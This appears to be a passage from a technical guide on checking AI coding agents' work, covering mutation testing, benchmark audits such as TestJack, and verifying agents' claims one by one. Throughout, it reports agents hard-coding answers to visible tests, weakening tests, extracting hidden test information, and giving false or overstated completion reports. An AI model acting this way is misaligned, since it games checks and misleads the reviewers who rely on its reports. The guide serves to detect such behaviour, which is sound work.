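The check has a serious gap because a weak test can fail on the old code for the wrong reason. If the old `parse_duration` stopped with an error on "2h15m", the agent's "is not None" test would fail there and pass on the new code, just as a good test would. The vacuous test of `save_settings` would also fail on the old code, because the function didn't exist yet. The check is still worth doing, since it takes only one extra test run.

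### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks whether the tests would fail if the code were wrong. A tool makes one small deliberate error in the code, runs all the tests, then undoes the error and makes another. Each altered copy is called a mutant, and the tests detect it if at least one of them fails.

Take the last line of `parse_duration`:

```diff
-         return 0
+         return 1
```

All four tests still pass. The three tests that check exact values never reach this line. The agent's test of "2h15m" does, but it checks only that the result "is not None", so it passes with 1 as well as 0.

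Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test could detect them. Testers call these equivalent mutants and leave them out of the score:

mutation score = mutants detected ÷ non-equivalent mutants

*AgentAssay* (2026) sets them aside in the same way in a version of the method for AI agents' workflows. Here are six mutants of `parse_duration`:

| Deliberate error | Test that fails |
|---|---|
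| 5400 becomes 5401 in the lookup table | "1h30m" |
| An hour becomes 3601 seconds | "2h" |
| A second counts as 2 seconds | "45s" |
| A minute becomes 61 seconds | none |
| The fallback returns 1 | none |
| The two factors in the multiplication swap places | none possible (equivalent) |

The tests detect three of the five non-equivalent mutants, for a score of 60%.

The surviving mutant with the 61-second minute is more informative than the score. Changing the length of a minute should make the visible test for "1h30m" fail, and in the working version of the function it would, because the result would be 5430. The test still passes in the faulty version because the function looks up the answer instead of calculating it.

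Mutation testing can hint at special-casing, but it mainly exposes tests that check nothing or have been weakened. A missing feature produces no mutants because there is no code to alter. A lookup table can raise the mutation score because the visible tests check its entries exactly.

How long the check takes depends on the tests. With 120 mutants and a test run of 30 seconds, it takes an hour. A team can save time by altering only the lines that the agent changed, and by first finding and skipping those that no test runs, since mutants there will always survive. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by agents and found that in 64.8% of the Python ones, the existing tests didn't run a single changed line. Agents' own tests improved coverage of the changed lines in only 22.5% of the Python pull requests that changed both code and tests.

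### Using the survivors to write better tests

An agent can use the surviving mutants to decide which tests to write next. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) had one AI model write tests for four Python modules, then asked a model from the same family to write tests for the mutants that survived. In this small sample, the extra tests detected an average of 78% of the survivors (95% confidence interval 59% to 94%).

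This method can keep wrong tests and reject correct ones when the code itself is wrong. Otterson discarded any new test that failed on the original code, on the assumption that the code was right. For `parse_duration`, an agent looking for the changed fallback could write a test that expects "2h15m" to give 0. That test passes on the submitted code and fails on the mutant, so it would be kept. The correct test, which expects 8100, would fail on the submitted code and be discarded. Someone has to check the expected values against the request, or the improved tests will pass only while the bug remains.

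### How strong agents' own tests are

Two large studies have used mutation testing to grade tests written by agents. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) removed the human tests from 240 open-source projects and asked Claude Code, Codex and Cursor to replace them. On average, each agent's tests detected more mutants than the human tests did. The lead was smaller on larger projects, and on the largest ones Codex's tests did about as well as the human tests.

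Part of this advantage came from the number of tests. Claude Code wrote more than seven times as many as the humans did. Human tests covered an average of 8.5 lines of code each, compared with 2.2 for Claude Code, 3.7 for Cursor and 11.6 for Codex.

The same researchers counted vacuous tests by replacing every function with a stub and seeing which tests still passed. The rate of vacuous tests was lowest in Python, and Claude Code had the highest rate on average. The Python stub returns `None`, so an "is not None" test fails against it and isn't counted as vacuous, even though it checks almost nothing. The number of tests that check almost nothing is therefore probably higher than the count.

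Researchers examined 675 records of Codex at work. In 11.1% of them, the final tests had a faulty oracle, the part of a test that determines whether the code's behaviour is correct. Sometimes Codex had identified the behaviour as wrong but still written a test that required it. Sometimes it had weakened a check until it no longer verified anything useful.

Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable result in *TestSuiteBench*. They gave agents written specifications for 165 applications, without the code, and asked for a full set of tests. Each mutant, a deliberately faulty version of an application, broke a single requirement.

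| Model | Tests that were valid | Mutants detected | Cost per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | $0.89 |

The best models wrote tests that were nearly all correct but missed almost half the errors. When the same models wrote the applications instead, the best two passed about 92% of the reference tests, so they had understood the specifications. Their tests tended to leave out combinations of inputs. For example, one program had to accept several files at once, but Sol tested it with only one.

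The two results are compatible because agents' tests can be better than the usual human ones and still miss many faults. Pasternak and colleagues compared agents' tests with those people actually write, which are often thin. Egashira and colleagues used a reference set that detects every mutant by design, and their mutants were harder to catch.

### Edits to tests and build settings

A reviewer can separate changes to the program from changes to everything that determines whether it passes: the tests, their input files, and the settings that control which tests run and how strict the tools are. Reading the second group first exposes weakened, skipped and deleted tests. A change from `==` to `is not` is much easier to spot in a list of 12 changes than among 600 new lines. A team can also restore the original tests and run them against the new code.

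This review misses shortcuts that the agent put in the program. Gomez used both an AI judge, which read the final code, and a separate check for edited test files. Their results could differ because the two methods used different evidence.

Many test edits are legitimate, so reviewers need to check that each one has a reason tied to the request. This should be manageable, because agents don't appear to edit existing tests especially often. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects. Within the same project and for changes of similar size, the odds that a pull request modified existing tests were 24–30% lower when an agent had taken part, and the odds that it deleted tests were 23–49% lower. Agents' pull requests added tests more often than people's, and when they modified tests, they were more likely to add checks.

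The study doesn't show how many of those edits weakened a test, and it leaves out changes that reviewers rejected. But it is evidence against the idea that agents routinely get their work accepted by removing tests.

### Matching literals in the code against the tests

A literal is a fixed value written directly into code, such as 5400 or "1h30m". A simple script can print the literals that appear in both the agent's new code and the tests. For `parse_duration` and its four tests, it would print "1h30m" and 5400, which together make up the special case.

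The script runs in seconds, but a person then has to check each match because some are legitimate. Numbers such as 0 and 1 turn up everywhere, and a request may specify an exact error message that belongs in both places. The script also misses any special case that doesn't contain the value itself. For example, an agent could write `90 * 60` instead of 5400, or have the program read the answers from the test file while it runs.

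### TestJack: checking submissions that already passed

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined most of these checks to audit coding benchmarks. Its system, released in October, examines submissions that have passed a benchmark's official tests.

An AI agent first sets up three copies of the project: one with the submission, one with the reference solution and one unchanged. The unchanged copy shows which official tests pass without any fix. The agent then breaks the request into separate requirements and notes which ones the tests cover. It looks for new code that no test runs, compares literals, checks for tampering and uses mutation testing to find behaviour the tests don't check.

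If the agent suspects that the code treats a particular input as a special case, it changes that input slightly. To confirm any fault, it must write a test that fails on the submission and passes on the reference solution. A second AI agent then decides whether the request called for the behaviour being tested. This second agent may not infer requirements from the reference solution, because a submission shouldn't fail merely for differing from it.

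In one case, a program for Open Library, an online book catalogue, had to move users' notes from one book record to another. If a note conflicted with one already there, the program had to keep both notes and count a failure. The official test had only one conflict. When it found a conflict, GPT-5.6 Sol's submission cancelled the entire move and always reported the number of failures as 1. TestJack ran one test with more conflicts and another with a conflict alongside a note that could move freely. The submission failed both.

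Matching literals wouldn't have settled this case, because 1 is such a common number. A review of test edits would have found nothing, since the submission didn't change the tests. Yao and colleagues also point out that the example in the request included the phrase "one failure", so the constant alone doesn't prove the model was gaming the test.

TestJack rejected about a third of the submissions it examined:

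| Benchmark | Passed the official tests | Rejected by TestJack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |
| **All** | **4,487** | **1,545** | **34.4%** |

Four in five rejections came from DeepSWE, so the overall figure largely reflects that benchmark. The figure also includes accidental omissions, so it isn't a rate of shortcuts. In another rejected submission, for example, the model added a field for image files to a music program but left out the database column needed to store it.

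The rejections are based on tests that anyone can rerun, so they are easier to verify than a judge's opinion. But AI agents decided what each request required, and requests can be unclear. Yao and colleagues found ambiguous requirements in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. The system also depends on the tasks being sound, which OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro gives reason to doubt.

The full audit is expensive, at about $9 per submission based on the published costs for the three benchmarks where the researchers also tried a cheaper version. That version audits a few submissions per task and reruns the resulting tests on the others. It cost 85% less and caught 72.4% of the submissions that the full audit had rejected, but only about half of its rejections matched the full audit's.

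### Honest mistakes and checks an agent can see

Held-out tests fail honest mistakes as well as shortcuts. This matters little when deciding whether to merge code, but counting shortcuts or penalising them in training requires a second piece of evidence, such as a hard-coded value that matches a visible test, or code that works on a visible test's input but fails on similar inputs.

Agents may learn to fit any check they can see. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed measure of success stays effective as models improve, so the checks have to improve with them. Hiding the checks helps, but METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden information about its tests.

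TestJack's results give some support to writing new checks for each submission. Yao and colleagues compared TestJack with SWE-ABS, which strengthens a benchmark's tests before seeing any submissions. Of the submissions that TestJack's full audit rejected, SWE-ABS found 9.9% and TestJack's cheaper version found 72.4%. The comparison favours TestJack because both were scored against its own audit.

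Some checks remain nearly as effective when the agent can see them. If an agent can see that a tool will try thousands of random combinations of hours and minutes, the easiest way to pass is to write a function that reads hours and minutes. A team could therefore show the agent its general rules but hide a few exact examples, and replace those examples once the agent has seen a failure.

### Which check exposes which shortcut

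In this table, "usually" means the check exposes a typical case, and "sometimes" means the result depends on the inputs, the rule or the reviewer. In the column for weakened tests, a check counts as "no" if it finds the bug behind a weakened test but not the weakening itself.

| Check | Special-casing | Weakened or deleted tests | Swallowed errors | Stubs | Vacuous tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
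| Held-out tests | usually | no | sometimes | usually | no |
| Changed inputs | usually | no | sometimes | sometimes | no |
| Property-based tests | usually | no | sometimes | sometimes | no |
| Comparison with the earlier version | no | no | usually | no | no |
| Comparison with a reference solution | usually | no | usually | usually | no |
| New tests on the old code | no | sometimes | no | no | sometimes |
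| Mutation testing | sometimes | usually | sometimes | no | usually |
| Review of test and build edits | no | usually | no | no | sometimes |
| Matching literals | usually | no | no | sometimes | no |

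## Checking an agent's claims against the code, one by one

Running `parse_duration` on "2h15m" shows that the function is wrong, but not which statements in the agent's description are true and which are false. A reviewer can tell them apart by checking each statement against evidence that could refute it.

### A procedure for the reviewer

1. Read the developer's request and note what it requires.
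2. Read the diff before the description, and write down what the code appears to do.
3. Split the description, commit messages and comments into single claims.
4. Sort the claims into four kinds. A claim of presence concerns what the change contains ("adds a test"). A claim of behaviour concerns what the code does when it runs. A claim of scope concerns how far the work reaches ("updates every page"). A claim of verification concerns a check that someone ran ("all tests pass").
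5. For each claim, name the evidence that would refute it.
6. Obtain that evidence.
7. Mark the claim supported, refuted or unverified.
8. Search the diff for changes that no claim mentions.

Step 2 reverses Google's advice to read the description first. That advice works well when authors disclose their weak points. A reviewer who has already seen that the function looks up a single string will be less easily swayed by a claim of "full support". The evidence that descriptions sway judgement comes mainly from AI reviewers, so for people this step is a precaution that takes little effort.

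*AfterVibe* (2026) describes a system that extracts checkable conditions from recorded coding sessions, a useful model for splitting an agent's account into claims. Each condition must be a yes/no question that a reviewer can answer from the diff, and the instructions rule out vague questions such as "Does the code work correctly?" Any correct solution should also get a "yes", so "Does the function use a regular expression?" is unsuitable because a correct solution might not use one.

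Deciding what evidence a claim needs before looking for it stops reviewers from accepting the first evidence they find. A reviewer who hasn't decided what would refute a claim of "comprehensive tests" may see a new test in the diff and move on.

A claim marked "supported" may have been only partly checked. *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short* (2026) presents a tool that compares statements in projects' contributor guides with the projects themselves, and labels each passage "supported" or "unverified". The "supported" label covers only the claims the tool checked, not everything in the passage. Similarly, one correct answer supports the claim that the function reads "1h30m", but not the claim that it reads combined durations in general, which a single wrong answer would refute.

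### The description of `parse_duration`, claim by claim

The agent's three sentences contain six claims:

| Claim | Kind | What would refute it | What the reviewer finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The function reads "1h30m" | Behaviour | Any answer except 5400 | 5400 | Supported |
| It fully supports combined durations | Behaviour | A wrong answer for another one | "2h15m" gives 0, not 8100 | Refuted |
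| It handles malformed input gracefully | Behaviour | A result the request doesn't allow | The request asks for an error, and "soon" gives 0 | Refuted |
| The change includes tests | Presence | No new test in the diff | One new test | Supported |
| The tests are comprehensive | Scope | A requirement that no test checks | The new test accepts any number, and none covers malformed text | Refuted |
| All tests pass | Verification | A failure in a fresh run | Four passes | Supported |

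Instead of arguing about what "gracefully" means, the reviewer can replace it with the request's own requirement, which is an error.

The comments contain claims too, and the diff refutes the one about "common duration values", since the table has a single entry.

The last step reveals the lookup table, which the description doesn't mention. If the old function raised an error for "soon", this step also shows that the new one doesn't, a change the description presents as an improvement by calling it "graceful error handling".

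### How a true claim makes the others more believable

"All tests pass" is the easiest of the six claims to confirm, because the reviewer can see the green test run. The run had only four tests, one of which could not have failed, but the claim directly follows "comprehensive tests" and so suggests that a thorough set passed.

Confirming one claim can also make the agent seem generally reliable. How much it should raise a reviewer's trust depends on how often that claim would be true in a bad description. Suppose 80 of 100 descriptions are accurate and 20 contain a serious falsehood. If the confirmed claim is true in half of the bad descriptions, 80 accurate and 10 bad ones remain, and the reviewer's confidence that the description is accurate should rise from 80% to 89%. But agents tend to keep working until the tests pass, so "all tests pass" might be true in 95% of the bad descriptions.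 Confirming that claim would leave 80 accurate and 19 bad ones, so confidence should rise only to 81%.

The same combination occurs in real sessions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". The pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed. The tests did pass, but they didn't check whether the agent had delivered the work.

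An agent can reach a correct conclusion and still make false statements alongside it. In one experiment in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), all 122 labels that the models delivered were correct, yet 16 of the responses misreported facts. The reviewer therefore has to judge each claim on its own evidence.

### The evidence each kind of claim needs

| Kind of claim | Evidence to obtain | How it can mislead |
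|---|---|---|
| Presence | A line in the diff | The line may have no effect |
| Behaviour | A run on an input the reviewer chose | Other inputs may fail |
| Scope | The list of changed files, plus a search for places that should have changed | A changed file may be only partly updated |
| Verification | A log of the command, run on the submitted version in a fresh environment | The check may cover less than the claim |

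One of Yang and colleagues' cases shows that a change can appear in the diff without having the effect the agent claims. An agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The new limit was in the code, but the page that ran the search always asked for 100 results, so the default never applied.

A claim about scope is false when the agent finishes only part of a job but reports all of it as done. In another case, a developer wanted a dropdown of domains on a settings page. The agent updated a form, built the program successfully and reported that all changes were in place. But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes. A reviewer can't spot this from the list of changed files alone. They have to search the project for every place where a user can enter a domain and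 compare the results with that list.

An agent that claims to have verified its code should provide a record of what it ran, when and on which version. The reviewer should check the claim in a fresh environment because the agent's own workspace may contain files or settings that it never submitted. A test run before the last edit is weak evidence about the final code, so *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) accepts an agent's claim of verification only if a relevant check followed the last change to the source code. Two versions of an agent system, each run 510 times, made unsupported claims in 22 runs (4.3%) and 32 runs (6.3%). An AI assistant judged the records, so these figures are approximate.

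A tool's full output matters too. One agent filtered a code-checking tool's output to show only the number of files checked, 236, and that no fixes were applied, then announced "All clean". That line showed only that the tool had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

Much of this evidence lies outside the diff. *VeeReview* (2026), a tool that looks for verification evidence in agents' pull requests, also retrieves the automated checks on the latest version, the linked request and the project's full file list, which it searches for existing tests. If the agent's log is unavailable, the reviewer can often run a new check instead. For example, if the agent claims it tested its work on Windows, the reviewer can run the program on Windows, although this doesn't verify that the agent did.

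### Claims that code can't settle

*CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a false reason that the diff doesn't expose. A change to Apache Doris, a database, removed a debugging line that could make a function report a file size of zero. The change was made to fix that bug, but the researchers paired it with an altered message saying it improved monitoring. None of the models they tested, under any of four prompting methods, flagged the message as false, and it is hard to see how they could have done so from the diff.

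Explanations of a fault's cause can be just as hard to confirm. In Yang and colleagues' study, an agent investigating silent audio claimed that one component was producing a silent stream, but its observations didn't rule out several other components. A replacement built successfully, but that didn't show that the original component had caused the fault. Confirming the cause would have required an experiment that changed one component at a time.

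Reviewers can't just ignore such claims. In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) found that developers value a change's stated purpose because it preserves the reasoning for people who work on the code later. A reviewer can mark a reason unverified and ask for its source, such as a bug report or a message from the developer. Claims about speed are easier to check, because anyone can time the program before and after the change. A claim that users will prefer the new design needs evidence from users.

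### Tools that check claims

Several tools automate parts of the procedure. They use different data and count different things, so their results don't form a ranking:

| Tool or test | What it compares | Alarms that were right | Mismatches found |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | Agent's report and record of its work | 90.9% | 87.0% |
| Same model with a one-line prompt | Agent's report and record of its work | 78.8% | 59.7% |
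| CodeFuse-CommitEval, average of six models | Commit message and diff | about 72% | 63.8% |
| METAMON | Documentation and behaviour | 72% | 48% |
| DocPrism | Documentation and code | 63% | not measured on the main set |
| Testora | Changes in behaviour and the pull request's text | 58% | 60% |

FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, comes closest to carrying out the whole procedure. It splits an agent's report into claims, compares each with the agent's commands and their results, and gives its evidence. The published rates imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims tested were false or unsupported. FaithDetector caught 421 of these and raised 42 false alarms. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged the mismatch, and the simpler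 prompt missed it.

The researchers labelled the claims themselves and acknowledge that their labels may contain the same errors as the detector's. The tool also needs the record of the session, which a reviewer on GitHub may not have. In their wider sample, 37.2% of 435 reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Gong and colleagues flagged far fewer pull requests, 1.7%, partly because their score compared only rough features of a description with the diff, while a single bad claim was enough to count a report here.

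For commit messages, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 alter real messages so that they no longer matched their diffs, then asked six open models to spot the mismatches. The researchers report that the models found 85.95% of the false messages and recognised 63.8% of the true ones. Their own breakdown by type of falsehood implies that these two figures are the wrong way round. It adds up to the lower figure for false messages, so the table above uses 63.8% and a recalculated share of correct alarms. The three best models found these shares:

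| What was false in the message | Kimi-K2 | gpt-oss-20B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It added a change that didn't exist | 94% | 96% | 84% |
| It named the wrong file | 91% | 90% | 79% |
| It left out significant changes | 85% | 81% | 73% |
| It gave the wrong purpose | 67% | 52% | 50% |

The models are good at claims of presence and much weaker on reasons.

Checking comments against code is a different problem because a comment nearly always leaves something out. Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *DocPrism*, found that models given ordinary prompts flagged mismatches in more than 80% of functions in popular projects, and often more than 90%. Many of the flags were for details the documentation didn't mention. DocPrism has the model sort its findings into documented behavior missing from the code, direct contradictions and undocumented details, then discards the last group. This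 cut the share of functions flagged to 17%. The discarded group matters more in a pull request, where an undocumented detail may be that the code no longer raises an error.

Older results can overstate how well a tool works. C4RLLaMA, an earlier tool, had a precision of 0.83 on artificial mismatches between comments and code, but only 0.08 on comments and code as they appear in real projects.

Comments written by people are often wrong too. Xu and colleagues confirmed such errors in 11% of the functions they examined. In *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025), an automated classifier flagged 15.05% of human comments as inconsistent with the code, compared with at most 4% of those written by language models. But the models were describing code they had been given, which is easier than reporting on a task they may have failed to finish.

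Other tools run the code. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) begins with a function from a widely used Java library whose documentation wrongly said it ignored upper and lower case. The comparison happens several layers down in other functions, so reading this one doesn't reveal the mistake, and a language model usually missed it. CASCADE has a model write tests from the documentation alone and runs them on the code. If a test fails, the model writes a new version of the function from the same documentation. To guard against bad tests, CASCADE reports a mismatch only if the new version passes a test that the existing code failed and fails none that the existing code passed. CASCADE found 13 previously unknown mismatches in real projects, and developers have fixed 10 of them.

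CASCADE would probably catch the sentence at the top of `parse_duration`, because a test for a duration such as "2h15m" would fail on the agent's code and pass on a correct version. It would miss the comment about graceful handling, which is inside the function and too vague to turn into a test. *METAMON* (2025) also uses tests, but it generates them from the code and uses a model to judge whether the behaviour they record fits the documentation.

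Testora, the tool presented in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025), helps with the last step of the procedure. It has a model write tests that run on both the old and the new code. When the results differ, the model uses the pull request's title, description and commit messages to decide whether the author intended the difference. Testora found 19 accidental faults in popular Python projects, taking an average of 12.3 minutes per pull request.

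With `parse_duration`, Testora might well find that "soon" used to cause an error and now gives 0. But the model could classify the change as intended, because the description says the code handles malformed input gracefully. Giving the tool the developer's request instead of the description should avoid this.

### Three quick checks

Gong and colleagues recommend three checks that don't require reading the diff in detail. The reviewer confirms that the diff isn't empty, considers whether the description is too brief for the amount of code changed, and looks for leftover template text such as "[WIP]" (work in progress).

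These three checks take seconds and should catch abandoned work and placeholder descriptions. The invented change passes all three, because its diff contains code and its description is a reasonable length for a small change and has no template text. The checks would also miss weakened tests and stubs, since none of them involves checking what the code does. They can't catch a false claim to have added tests if the diff contains other changes. Comparing the files mentioned in the description with the list of changed files would catch that claim and takes little longer.

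The length check can also count against a short, accurate description, a limitation Gong and colleagues acknowledge in their own score. An agent can pass the check by writing more. The three checks therefore give good reason to send a change back, but not to approve it.

### What checking costs, and which claims to check first

Checking every claim in every change would take more time than most teams have. Xu and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to judge each function that DocPrism flagged, even with the conflicting text highlighted. At 5 minutes each, the six claims about `parse_duration` would take half an hour, though most need much less.

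Surveys suggest that reviewers are already short of time, but the companies behind them sell products for checking code and benefit from the impression that teams can't cope:

- In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, adds that 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote.
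- In a survey by Sonar, a code review company, 96% of developers didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but fewer than half said they review it before committing it. According to ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’*, 38% found it more work to review than a colleague's code. A change that nobody reviews before the commit may still get a review before the merge.
- In a survey for Black Duck, which sells security testing, 52% of teams named manual review as a source of friction with AI-generated code, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind* reports.

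A reviewer with limited time can rank claims by the harm of being wrong. The expected loss from a claim is the chance that it is false multiplied by the work lost if it is. These figures are invented:

| Claim | Chance it is false | Work lost if false | Expected loss | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supports combined durations | 10% | 20 hours | 2 hours | 2 minutes |
| Still reads every old settings file | 5% | 40 hours | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
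| Removes an unused line | 2% | 5 minutes | 6 seconds | 1 minute |

The first two claims are worth checking, but the third isn't. A check that finds only half the faults would prevent half the expected loss, which for the first two claims still far outweighs the effort of checking.

Even a false claim that the developer catches takes time to resolve. Yang and colleagues found that dealing with one took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's working time (median 5.6 minutes), excluding time the agent spent waiting for the user. A false claim that nobody catches can do far more harm. One agent reported that a website was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined an older version and the new one hadn't started.

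Claims of completion are worth checking before admissions of failure. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build or improve other agents, compared the agents' final reports with the records of their work. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records.

Reviewers should also look for unmentioned changes where they could do the most harm. Help Net Security's *AI-generated code risks reach security, legal, and compliance teams* (2026) reports on a survey by Flux, another vendor, in which the changes hardest to notice were also the most damaging: changes to security, changes to the outside software a project depends on, and slowdowns. A reviewer can start with the files that control logins and permissions and the file that lists the project's dependencies.

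A team can shift some of the checking to the agent by requiring evidence with each claim. Yang and colleagues propose that agents report the version checked, the conditions, the record that supports the claim and anything still unverified. For `parse_duration`, such a report might read: "Returns 5400 for '1h30m'. Other combined durations return 0. Malformed text returns 0 instead of raising an error." A reviewer would know at once that the work was unfinished and could confirm the report with three short runs. Nobody has yet tested whether reports like this improve reviewers' decisions. Yang and colleagues also warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out, so a team would still have to search the diff for anything missing from the report.
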